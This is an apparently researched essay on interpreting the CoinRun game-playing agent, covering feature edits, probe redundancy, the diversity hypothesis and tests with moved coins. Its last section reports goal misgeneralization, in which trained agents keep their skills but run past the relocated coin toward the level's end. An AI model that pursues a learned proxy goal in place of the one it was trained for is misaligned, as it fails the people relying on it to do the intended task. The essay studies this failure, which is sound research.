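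$$\frac{12.76 - 0.37}{32.20 - 0.37} = \frac{12.39}{31.83} \approx 39\%$$

of the way. Sampling error on this figure is only about one percentage point.

The scale is slightly distorted because a character can die only once per level. If fatal collisions happen at random, at the same average rate in every level, a death rate of $p$ corresponds to an average of $-\ln(1-p)$ potential collisions per level. Repeating the calculation with these collision rates gives about 35%. Either way, the edited agent kept well over half of its ability to avoid buzzsaws.

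The 39% figure measures deaths, so it doesn't mean that the agent missed 39% of buzzsaws. The agent may have detected most of them too late, or missed them only against certain backgrounds, and either could produce the same overall rate.

Hilton and colleagues briefly tried repeating the editing procedure. They could make the agent only about 50% blind to buzzsaws, which corresponds to dying on them in about 16% of levels, before its other abilities suffered. They concluded that the network had ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the feature in their interface. They reported no test with invisible enemies, so we can't calculate a blindness percentage for the enemy edit.

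### Where the remaining detection could come from

Everything the policy receives passes through layer 2b, so if the edited agent still avoided buzzsaws it could see, the rest of that layer's activations must have contained information about them. The "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" direction from the earlier list of 16 may have carried some of it. If so, removing that direction would also have removed information about platforms, which would be consistent with the team's difficulty in going beyond 50%. Layer 3a could also recognize a buzzsaw from several channels that each respond to part of one.

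Later work suggests that information often survives in this way. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied small sequence-processing networks using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's activations. Researchers often delete the direction a probe uses and treat the network's loss of accuracy as a measure of how much it relied on the fact. Jiang trained a new probe after the deletion, and it did as well as the old one. On a task that required tracking whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, one probe scored 0.987 before the deletion and its replacement scored 0.988 after it.

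Suppose, for example, that a layer stores the same fact $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second. The network's accuracy collapses if the rest of the network was using the first copy, even though the fact is still there, but doesn't change if it was using the second. Neither result shows whether the network could work without the fact.

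The CoinRun edit may combine these two cases. The agent clearly depended on the direction the team deleted, but the deletion probably left other evidence of buzzsaws in the layer. A researcher could easily run Jiang's check here by training a probe to find buzzsaws in the edited activations and measuring how often it succeeds.

Jiang then deleted directions one after another until a new probe did no better than chance, or until 100 of the layer's 128 directions were gone. On two of the three tasks, deleting single directions had removed at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy. Deleting the whole set removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 4%.

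On the third task, tracking how deeply brackets were nested, deleting 100 random directions was enough to reduce the networks' performance by between 31% and 64%. The more directions a researcher removes, the harder it is to tell whether a network has become blind to the targeted feature or has been damaged more generally. This is a serious problem in CoinRun, where layer 2b has only 32 channels, and it could explain why repeated editing soon harmed the agent's other abilities.

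Repeated deletion removes only what a linear probe can find, and a network may store the same information in a nonlinear form. In one of Jiang's runs, the new probe's accuracy fell to chance, but the network still solved the task.

Studies of other game-playing agents have also found several detectors for one object. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer, that tracked the position of a piece of cheese. They could partly redirect the agent by editing those channels, but moving the cheese worked better, so they concluded that the network had further detectors. Similarly, in the test with invisible buzzsaws, changing the game had a larger effect than editing every detector the researchers had identified.

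In another maze agent, information about the cheese was spread over many directions. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained a probe to detect cheese at one position and broke its weights into components. The largest component accounted for 30% of the variance, and it took 16 components to reach 90%. These figures describe what the probe used, and the agent may have needed fewer directions.

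Both maze networks were larger or more complicated than Hilton's, but redundancy also appears in a network modelled on his. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* describes an agent with five convolutional layers that plays Heist, a Procgen game about collecting keys. In the first layer, five channels could each identify the blue key with more than 90% accuracy. Deeper in the network, the same channel responded to several objects at different strengths. Deleting such a channel would affect how the agent treats all those objects.

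### Relevance and replaceability

Redundancy also explains why attribution and editing can give different estimates of a feature's importance, as in the earlier example of two channels that both detect the coin. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how much a channel is related to a network's task from whether other channels in its layer can replace it. In three kinds of image classifier, measures of replaceability were the more reliable guide to which channels the researchers could remove.

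The CoinRun attributions are closer to a measure of a feature's relevance, while the edit tests whether the remaining channels can replace the feature. If the edit had done nothing, the buzzsaw label could still have been correct. The edit had a large effect, so the remaining channels could replace the feature only in part.

Some of the surviving detection may not have been active in the original agent. When researchers disable part of a language model, other parts often seem to make up for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which named this behaviour, found that when one attention layer was removed, another had a larger effect on the output. The weights stay the same, but later units receive different inputs and so produce different outputs.

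Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent repair comes from interactions that existed before anything was deleted. Suppose one unit adds 10 to a score, and a later unit always subtracts 30% of what the first adds. The net effect is 7. Deleting the first unit also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. The later unit seems to have compensated for the loss, but it only stopped subtracting. Ahmad and colleagues call the later unit a counterweight.

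They tested this by turning a signal down in steps while four language models judged statements true or false. For 68 of the 81 later directions they tested, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal's strength. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. If a later unit switched on only when the signal failed, its contribution would have stayed level and then jumped.

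Nobody has shown that the CoinRun network contains counterweights, but the same experiment would be simple to run. The edit could remove a fraction $t$ of the direction instead of all of it:

$$P_t = I - t\,\frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

With $v = (3, 1)$ and $t = 0.5$, the activation (6, 2) becomes (3, 1). Measuring the action scores at several values of $t$ would show whether the agent's response to buzzsaws weakens steadily or stays strong until the signal is nearly gone. The published results include only the death rates at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$.

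### Were there side effects?

Hilton and colleagues reported that the edits had "no statistically measurable effects on the agent's other abilities". The data for the buzzsaw edit support this. In 10,000 levels, deaths by left-moving enemies stayed at 16, deaths by right-moving enemies fell from 12 to 8, and other failures fell from 8 to 5. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

But because the original agent rarely died, the test could detect only large changes. Deaths from left-moving enemies had to rise from 16 to about 30 for the difference to reach two standard errors. The edit could have made the agent 50% more likely to die this way without the team noticing.

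Deaths on buzzsaws can also hide other weaknesses, since a level ends at the first death. With invisible buzzsaws, the same agent's rate of all other failures fell from 0.36% to 0.15%, because it died before meeting many of the enemies. The effect should be smaller for the edited agent, which died on buzzsaws in 13% of levels, compared with 32% for the unedited agent with invisible buzzsaws. Counting deaths per enemy encountered would avoid the problem.

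The enemy edit is harder to reconcile with the claim. Deaths by right-moving enemies rose from 12 to 97 in 10,000 levels, a difference of about eight standard errors. This increase makes up about one in six of the additional deaths by enemies.

The team explains the extra deaths by noting that moving enemies can change direction. Cobbe and colleagues describe the enemies in the Procgen version as pacing back and forth. An agent that fails to react to an enemy moving left may therefore hit it just after it turns round, and the collision would be counted under "moving right". If so, the intended blindness caused the extra deaths.

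It's also possible that the deleted direction helped the agent detect enemies moving right. All enemies leave white trails, and one channel could respond strongly to a left-moving enemy and weakly to a right-moving one. The death rates fit both explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher could check which way the enemy was moving when it came into view in each of the 97 collisions, or test the edited agent in levels where enemies never turn.

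Failure rates can also miss changes in behavior that don't kill the character. When Oozeer and colleagues disabled the last convolutional layer of their maze agent, it still solved the mazes but took more steps on average. An edited CoinRun agent might similarly hesitate or jump at the wrong moment and still reach the coin. Hilton and colleagues reported only whether and how the agents failed.

### What the edit established

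Editing the network showed that features found through the value function also affected the agent's behaviour, which attribution could not show. The team had found both features by analysing the value estimate, and deleting them changed how often the agent hit the corresponding objects. The value output doesn't choose actions, so the change must have reached the policy through the layers that the policy and value outputs share.

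Editing the network also tested the labels in a way that example images cannot. The label "buzzsaw", based on a gallery of image patches, predicted which of several kinds of death would increase after the edit. The direction swap in the simulator project relied on similar reasoning.

The result doesn't show that the buzzsaw feature detects only buzzsaws. If it also responded to a harmless background object, losing that response might not cause any more deaths. The coin feature, for example, also responds to the velocity square, and counting deaths would be a poor way to discover that. The team also didn't publish an edit of the coin feature, so the causal evidence covers two hazards but not the coin, which earns the reward.

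Both edits made the agent worse. Hilton and colleagues left open whether editing could improve an agent, which is much harder than blinding it to something. Correcting a mistake requires knowing what the later layers should do instead, as well as where the relevant signal is. Some of the agent's failures can't be fixed by this kind of edit. New weights might make the agent more cautious, but they can't give the network a memory of a buzzsaw hidden behind an enemy.

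Some evidence suggests that interventions can help an agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers found internal representations of the agent's planned moves and altered them to encourage the best solution in levels that the agent couldn't otherwise solve. They report that these interventions influenced its behaviour as expected. But the researchers changed the agent's activations during play, not its weights, and had to know which behaviour to encourage.

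## Does more varied training make features easier to interpret?

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features mainly in one layer of their network, and only after training the agent on many different game levels. This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis: a network will usually develop features that people can understand at a particular level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data vary enough at that level. Colours and textures are at a low level of abstraction, objects such as coins and buzzsaws are at a middle level, and the game's rules and the relationships between objects are at a high level.

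If the hypothesis is right, game-playing agents should become easier to interpret as researchers train them in more varied environments. "Understanding RL Vision" still calls the hypothesis "highly unproven".

### The two halves of the hypothesis

The "only if" half means that a network trained on too little variety won't develop interpretable features. Hilton and colleagues reason that people can understand a feature only if it is fairly general, like a detector that responds to buzzsaws wherever they appear. Training on the same few levels doesn't favor such a detector, because the network can do just as well by memorizing what to do at each spot.

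In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels in a fixed order, with every attempt starting at the first level and ending when the agent failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then chose the levels at random, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over. This supports the claim about memorizing, but the experiment didn't test whether memorized features are hard to understand.

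The "if" half means that enough variety will produce interpretable features. Hilton and colleagues expect this to hold very often, because they think a lack of variety is usually what stops a network from generalizing. But they don't expect it to hold always, since a feature must also be relevant to the task. For example, the character in CoinRun comes in several colours, but its colour doesn't affect play, so the network doesn't need a feature for it, however often the colour changes.

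Both halves of the argument depend on generalization. The first is that varied training leads to general features, and the second is that people can understand general features. A full test would therefore measure how varied the data are, how well the network generalizes, and how well people understand its features. Most later studies measured only two of these.

### Why the object layer was the readable one

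CoinRun's level generator rearranges walls, platforms, enemies and hazards, so layouts vary widely. But the game has only a handful of textures, and the same few physical rules govern movement in every level.

The readable features were mostly about objects and their positions, which is the level of abstraction at which the training data varies. Layer 2b detects these, and most of its features correspond to things a player would recognize. The lower layers seemed to consist mostly of memorized colour configurations. The higher layers seemed to mix combinations of objects in ways the team couldn't decipher.

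This match is suggestive, but there are other possible explanations. The team chose a shallow network, which helped to concentrate the object detectors in one layer. Vocabulary may also matter, because players have words for coins and buzzsaws but not for "a low platform with an enemy about to turn round on it". A feature that detects the latter could be just as orderly and still seem uninterpretable. The team also formed the hypothesis after noticing the pattern, so the pattern isn't an independent test of it.

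A better test would add low-level variety and check whether low-level features become readable. Hilton and colleagues came close to this when they retrained the agent with random sprites, but the gradient-based images were still unreadable. They concluded that the hypothesis may need refining, and that variety may have to be judged against what the task requires, since pixel shortcuts still worked with random sprites. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because anyone who adds variety and still finds unreadable features can say that the task didn't require better ones.

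### Training on 100 to 100,000 levels

In its main test, the team varied the number of training levels across seven settings and trained two networks at each. They measured how often each network completed levels it had never played, over 10,000 attempts. Two researchers then independently judged the eight features that the interface found in each network, without knowing how many levels the network had trained on. They considered whether a feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. A background object, for example, should have no effect.

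In the table, the success rates are averages over the two networks, and the interpretability scores are averages over the four combinations of network and researcher.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
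| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

Networks trained on more levels generally had features that were easier to interpret. Every interpretability rating of a network trained on 10,000 or more levels was higher than every rating of a network trained on 1,000 or fewer. All 14 networks completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so the less interpretable ones hadn't simply failed to learn the game.

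But interpretability and generalization didn't always rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on new levels rose from 63% to 74%, but interpretability didn't improve. Between 30,000 and 100,000, the failure rate on new levels fell from 1.2% to 0.7%, and again interpretability didn't improve. Nearly all the gain in interpretability came between 1,000 and 30,000 levels. It seems a network can get somewhat better at new levels without developing features that people recognize.

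The ratings are too noisy to reveal small changes. One researcher gave one of the 100-level networks 52.5%, and the other gave it 8.75%. (With eight features, these figures are possible only if some received partial credit, so the percentages are average scores.) Without the higher rating, the average for 100 levels would be 9% instead of 20%, and the apparent drop between 100 and 300 levels would become a small rise. The researchers also disagreed about which of the two networks trained on 10,000 levels was more interpretable. One gave them 90% and 54%, and the other gave them 56% and 73%. On average, the researchers' ratings of the same network differed by 17 percentage points.

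Hilton and colleagues called the scoring subjective and noisy, and said the results should be considered "primarily illustrative". The blinding was imperfect because the researchers could see a graph of each network's value estimate, and a smooth graph suggests few training levels. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which favours results that show a trend.

### A network that counts down

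When the agent was trained on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly as it moved through a level. Hilton and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had memorized how many steps were left. The features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant background objects.

Training rewards the network for tracking how many steps remain before the agent reaches the coin. Because future reward is discounted, the correct value rises steadily as the agent gets closer, so predicting it exactly requires information about the distance to the coin, even when the coin is off the screen. A distinctive piece of background can identify the agent's location, and therefore the number of steps left, in a memorized level but not in an unfamiliar one.

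Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with two levels of Ninja, another Procgen game. The opening screens show equivalent situations, and in both the agent should move right. But a trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so the correct values differ. The shorter level has a black background and the longer one a blue background, so a network can improve its value estimates by associating black with a higher value, although the policy doesn't need this information.

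In the CoinRun experiment, the researchers rated features that mattered to the value function, so they may have missed features the agent used to choose actions. A network trained on 100 levels might have used background landmarks to estimate the value and ordinary obstacle detectors to choose actions. It completed 63% of new levels, so it had probably learned something about obstacles. But if those detectors had little effect on the value estimate, they wouldn't have been among the eight features the researchers rated. Repeating the experiment with features that matter to the action scores would show whether a lack of variety in training makes features hard to interpret in general or mainly affects those used to estimate the value.

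Raileanu and Fergus also improved generalization without adding levels. They trained agents on 200 levels, using separate networks for the policy and the value function. They trained the policy network to hide which of two frames came earlier in a level, so that its features couldn't track how much of the level remained. These agents set a new record for generalization on Procgen. If variety helps only by discouraging memorization, this method should also make the policy's features easier to interpret, even with few levels. Rating how interpretable those features are would be a good test of the "only if" half of the diversity hypothesis.

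### Can people understand memorized features?

The CoinRun raters marked features down for responding to irrelevant background objects. Yet such a feature could have a clear description, such as "this bush appears 40 steps before the coin in level 17." Because the raters counted these features as uninterpretable, the finding that networks which memorize are harder to interpret is partly circular.

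Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, found that memorization can look messy or orderly depending on what a researcher plots. Shan Carter and Chris Olah worked on both this paper and the CoinRun study. The team trained tiny networks to compress a list of 10,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero, into two numbers and then restore the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b)$$

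Here $x$ is the original list, $h$ is the compressed pair and $x'$ is the attempted reconstruction. Each position in the list counts as one feature of the data, and the matching column of $W$ gives that feature's coordinates on a two-dimensional plot.

When the team used few training examples, the features formed a messy scatter. The values of $h$ for the training examples, however, formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner, because the network had stored examples instead of features. With many training examples, five of the features formed a neat pentagon, and the network mostly did not represent the rest.

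Someone who looked only for features would have called the memorizing network uninterpretable. A CoinRun network trained on 100 levels might look messy for the same reason. It may have mostly stored particular places in particular levels, while people search it for object detectors.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the experiment, found that the smallest networks began learning general features once each feature had appeared about ten times. If a feature is present in one of every 1,000 examples, that takes about 10,000 examples. Repetition alone can't be enough in CoinRun, since 100 levels already contain 100 coins. The coins probably have to appear in so many different surroundings that memorizing the surroundings is no longer the easier solution.

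Jermyn also repeated a single example five times in a set of 30,000. The network stored that example alongside four general features, in place of a fifth. Hilton and colleagues had asked whether hard-to-interpret features remain in a network even when its training data are varied. At least in this toy case, a memorized example can persist among general features, and a method that searches only for general features would miss it.

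The amount of data needed also depends on how well the network is optimized. Henighan and colleagues had found that networks memorized sets of up to about 1,000 examples and learned general features from sets above about 10,000, but they couldn't explain what happened in between. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) reported that the behavior in this middle range was an artifact of poor optimization. When the researchers tried a range of learning rates, the memorizing solution fitted the training data best up to about 500,000 examples. As the data grew, the networks went from memorizing single examples to memorizing clusters of similar ones. So there may be no fixed amount of variety that is "enough", even for one task and one architecture.

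### Larger collections of images

If variety makes features interpretable, networks trained on huge collections of web images might be easier to understand than older ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested nine image networks with more than 1,900 participants. Participants did Borowski and colleagues' task of choosing between two new images, with both strongly and weakly activating images for reference.

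Two of the comparisons paired networks of the same type, one trained on about 1 million images and the other on 400 million. The extra data did not make the networks easier to interpret overall. None of the nine networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old.

In the networks trained on 400 million images, however, the later layers were clearly more interpretable than the early ones. This pattern was much weaker in the networks trained on less data. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large-scale training may help later layers and harm early ones. This could fit the hypothesis that more variety at a given level of abstraction makes features at that level more interpretable, if web images add more variety in objects and scenes than in edges and textures. But the study didn't measure variety at each level.

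*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a flaw in the test by replacing the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60% for one network and 54% for another, apparently by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. The first network had scored higher in the original study, by 83% to 80%, but the second was ahead when the scores were measured against these new baselines.

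Colin and colleagues designed a different test, in which people either clicked where a feature would be active in a new image or described the feature in words. They analysed answers from 377 participants about six networks. A conventional network trained on labelled photographs scored 86 on the clicking task. Four similarly sized general-purpose networks, of a type usually trained on much larger datasets, scored between 71 and 80, and people described their features less accurately and less consistently. Interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on image tasks, though six networks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

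These results are compatible with the diversity hypothesis, which requires only that the data be diverse enough. A million photographs in 1,000 categories may already be diverse enough. The CoinRun ratings also stopped rising at around 30,000 training levels. The image networks also differed in their training objectives, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of variety. But they count against the hope that networks will keep getting easier to interpret as their training data become more varied.

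### Robots trained on more varied tasks

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, studied networks that control robot arms. These networks are closer to the CoinRun agent because they also turn images into actions. The team extracted features with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express activations using a few components from a large set.

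They compared two versions of a control network called π0.5. One was fine-tuned on LIBERO, a collection of 40 simulated tabletop tasks in about 20 settings. The other was fine-tuned on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings from many locations. A sample of 2,000 DROID recordings contained 1,545 different instructions.

The team called a feature general if it responded to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many recordings, and memorized if it was specific to one recording, scene or narrow task. General features made up 2.6% of the total for LIBERO and 10.8% for DROID. The diversity hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, but about nine in ten DROID features were still memorized.

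Some of the difference may come from how the researchers classified features. They fitted a separate formula to each dataset, using 30 hand-labelled features per dataset. The formulas use how often a feature switches on in a recording, what share of recordings it appears in, how strong it is and how long it stays on. For a feature that switches on 1.5 times per recording on average, appears in half the recordings, has a peak strength of 0.2 and stays on for a tenth of the recording each time, the LIBERO formula gives a 40% probability of being general and the DROID formula gives 62%. The same measurements would therefore count as memorized in one dataset and general in the other. Separate formulas are defensible, because appearing in half of a very varied set of recordings is stronger evidence that a feature is general, but they make the two percentages harder to compare.

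The more varied data also didn't make the features easier to interpret. Swann and colleagues examined random samples by hand and judged 34 of 40 LIBERO features and 31 of 40 DROID features interpretable, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They counted memorized features as interpretable because a person can say which scene or recording the feature responds to. Under that definition, variety made features more general but no more interpretable, though the same features might have supported the hypothesis under the CoinRun raters' stricter definition.

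In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness in labelling features in robot policies by watching video. A feature may be active whenever the robot grasps something but play no part in the grasp. They also warn that a robot can complete its tasks without the clean, transferable features that researchers hope to find.

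### Separating variety from generalization

In the CoinRun experiment, adding levels increased both variety and generalization, so we can't tell from the results which one made the features more interpretable. Experiments with language models have done more to separate the two.

*Facts in Stats* (2025) shows that training on data with little variety can damage a model's features, as well as the way its last layer uses them. The researchers trained a model on low-variety data, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on varied data, but this didn't repair the model. In the reverse experiment, a last layer trained on low-variety data could still make good use of features learned from varied data, but performance fell when the whole model continued training on low-variety data. A similar experiment in CoinRun would freeze the convolutional layers of a 100-level agent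 and retrain its dense layers on unlimited levels.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that training can also be unstable at intermediate levels of variety. Language models trained on less varied data settled on memorizing examples, while those trained on more varied data settled on general rules. The researchers used 50 random starting points for each mixture of data. The CoinRun experiment had only two networks per setting, so it could easily have missed this kind of variation.

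Li and Webb (2026) provide the most controlled evidence in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small models to complete patterns of arbitrary words. Given an example such as "cup tree tree" (pattern ABB), the model should complete "sun door" with "door". Given "cup tree cup" (pattern ABA), it should answer "sun".

A model could solve this by representing the abstract roles A and B, whatever words fill them. To check, Li and Webb calculated the average activations for each role, $\hat e_A$ and $\hat e_B$, at the last word of the example. They then swapped one for the other:

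$$z \leftarrow z - \hat e_A + \hat e_B$$

If the model uses abstract roles, this change should make it answer as if the example had followed the other pattern. The flip rate is the share of trials in which that happens. Like the CoinRun edits, it measures a causal effect, and it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a feature.

| What the researchers varied | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety |
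|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% with 50 words | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of patterns (100-word vocabulary) | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of words restricted to one role | Near 0% when all were | 98% when none were |

In the last row, every word always played the same role in training. The models still answered nearly all new examples of the same kind correctly, but their flip rate was near zero. They could answer these examples correctly by learning which words were As and which were Bs. Models with a small vocabulary failed when the researchers reversed the roles. Doing well on new examples therefore doesn't guarantee abstract features if the training data allow a shortcut, as they do in CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far right.

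Li and Webb also found an exception to the "only if" half. With vocabularies of 50 or 100 words, the flip rate was low when the models first reached 95% accuracy, but rose sharply when training continued well past that point. Hilton and colleagues had speculated that large enough networks might develop interpretable features even without varied data. Long training appears to be another way to develop such features without it.

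However, the flip rate only detects a mechanism that the researchers already had in mind. A model that has memorized a list of As and Bs has a flip rate near zero, even though the list is very easy to understand. The experiment is strong evidence that variety promotes abstract features, but weaker evidence about whether people find those features easier to interpret.

### What a blinded test would need

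Nobody appears to have run a direct, blinded test of the diversity hypothesis, in which only the variety of the training data changes and raters can't guess how varied it was. Li and Webb controlled the variety but had no raters, while Colin and colleagues had hundreds of participants but compared networks that differed in other ways.

CoinRun would suit such a test because Hilton and colleagues released the networks they trained on different numbers of levels. Participants could look at patches that activate a feature, then click where they expect it to be active in another frame, without seeing the value graph. The test should use frames from both training levels and new levels. If people could predict a 100-level network's features in its training levels but not in new ones, those features would be understandable but specific to the levels the network had memorized. If people couldn't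 predict them in either, the "only if" half of the diversity hypothesis would have much stronger support than the original ratings gave it.

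## Does the agent pursue the coin?

The interface makes it look as if the agent recognizes coins and heads for them. One of the features that Hilton and colleagues found in layer 2b detects coins, and its value attribution is usually positive, meaning that detecting a coin usually raises the agent's estimate of future reward.

But we can't tell from the agent's training whether that is right. The level generator rearranged the platforms, enemies and hazards but never the coin, which always lay at the far right beside a wall. An agent that heads for the coin, one that heads for the end wall and one that keeps moving right will all earn the same reward. The attribution doesn't distinguish them either. A coin on the screen means the agent is about to succeed, so an accurate value function can use the coin to predict reward whatever the agent is heading for.

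### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these possibilities by moving the coin. They used PPO and a network based on IMPALA to train agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was at a random place that the character could reach.

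In the altered levels, the agents still jumped over chasms and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random starting points behaved the same way. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or acts at random.

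OpenAI had not studied these agents, so the team also ran OpenAI's published network in the altered game. Like the others, it ignored the coin and kept going right unless it happened to run into the coin. Unfortunately, the team gave no success rate for this check, which is the most direct evidence about the 2020 agent's goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, show an agent that has overshot the coin and keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. This is weaker evidence than it may seem about whether the agent pursues the coin. The character is always at the centre of the picture, and in training the level ended as soon as it touched the coin, so the agent never saw a coin to its left. The agent's earlier jump over the coin, when the coin was still ahead, is better evidence.

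### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores coins will still collect many of them, because they are often in its path. To interpret a success rate, we therefore need to know how many coins such an agent would collect.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment to measure whether the agent pursues the coin. They tested the trained agent over 1,000 episodes with the coin in different places, and then made the coin invisible. The agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. It apparently collected coins only when it hit them by chance on its way to the end of the level.

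Langosco and colleagues also compared their agents with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Even agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than such a policy would. A weak attraction to coins could explain this, but the agents still usually ran past the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues' trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 altered levels. A baseline script that randomly moved right, jumped right or moved down and right collected it in 55.50%.

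With samples this large, a gap of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. (If both figures come from 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points.) But the script can't see lava or enemies any more than it can see coins, so it dies or gets stuck in places where the trained agent survives, and an agent that gets further will bump into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly account for the whole gap. The invisible-coin test avoids the problem because it compares the agent with itself.

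They also trained an agent to do better, using a proprietary method called ACE. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 altered levels without reward. The algorithm then produced two guesses about what the original reward had been for, which amounted to reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. A person could choose the second guess by comparing two pictures. After 100,000 further training steps on that guess, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins. A version trained to pursue both guesses equally, without a person choosing between them, collected 65.42%.

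The algorithm needed images from the altered levels, but not rewards, to identify the coin as a possible goal. It compared those images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training. The better agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so some of the standard agent's misses may have causes other than the wrong goal.

### A few misplaced coins in training

Langosco and colleagues reduced the failure by putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. On their graph, the rate at which agents missed the coin in testing fell to roughly a third of what it had been. Randomizing the coin's position in more levels reduced it further.

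Misplacing the coin in 2% of training levels is enough to matter to an agent that already plays well. If an agent that always runs right misses about 41% of misplaced coins, as the one tested by Armstrong and colleagues did, it will fail about 0.8% of all its training levels (0.02 × 0.41) for this reason. OpenAI's agent failed less than 1% of ordinary levels for all reasons combined. A skilled agent could therefore halve its remaining failures by learning to go for the coin.

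Shah and colleagues found that an agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level even though the coin was always somewhere in the last 20% during training.

Mazes seem to require more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the team varied the cheese's position within a small region around the corner during training, the agents still used the corner as a guide, and they stopped only when the region was quite large.

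This complicates the diversity hypothesis. CoinRun's levels varied enough to produce clear object detectors and a skilled agent, but the coin's position never varied, so the agent didn't need to connect its coin detector to a goal. Learning the intended goal seems to require a different kind of variety than developing readable features does.

### Is "move right" a goal?

One might object that an agent that keeps moving right has no goal, only a habit. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to decide. Take a recorded path $\tau$ through the game and calculate how likely it is under two kinds of explanation:

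$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The first sum covers possible goals $R$. Each term is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would take this path, multiplied by the prior probability of $R$. The second sum does the same for "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules for reacting to the current observation. Goal misgeneralization means that the agent earns little reward but, on average, goals explain its paths better than devices do.

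The team tested the definition on a 20×20 grid. One path came from a policy that walked to where its target used to be, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path was goal-seeking. The probability was 0.067 for a path from a policy that had memorized one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere.

They did not calculate these probabilities for CoinRun, because the sums quickly become impractical in a large environment. So it is still unsettled whether running right counts as a goal there under the definition. Shah and colleagues use a looser test, which requires only that the behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, not that the network represents a goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also applies a behavioural definition of intention to CoinRun agents.

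"Reach the right-hand end" fairly describes the agent's behaviour, but that doesn't show that the network represents the right-hand end. An agent could behave this way if it preferred to move right by default and reacted to obstacles.

### The 2020 tools on moved coins

In 2021, the team that moved the coins ran Hilton and colleagues' tools in the altered game to investigate why the coin has positive attribution if the agent ignores it.

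They first looked at the value attribution, which was positive for the coin in ordinary levels but generally not in the altered levels.

Next, they repeated the search for features on observations from the altered game. The original search had found one direction whose example patches showed coins. The new search found several directions whose examples included many coins, but mixed with buzzsaws in some cases and with coloured ground in others. None seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. The team called these results somewhat inconclusive. The network was sensitive to coins in some way, but it wasn't clear how.

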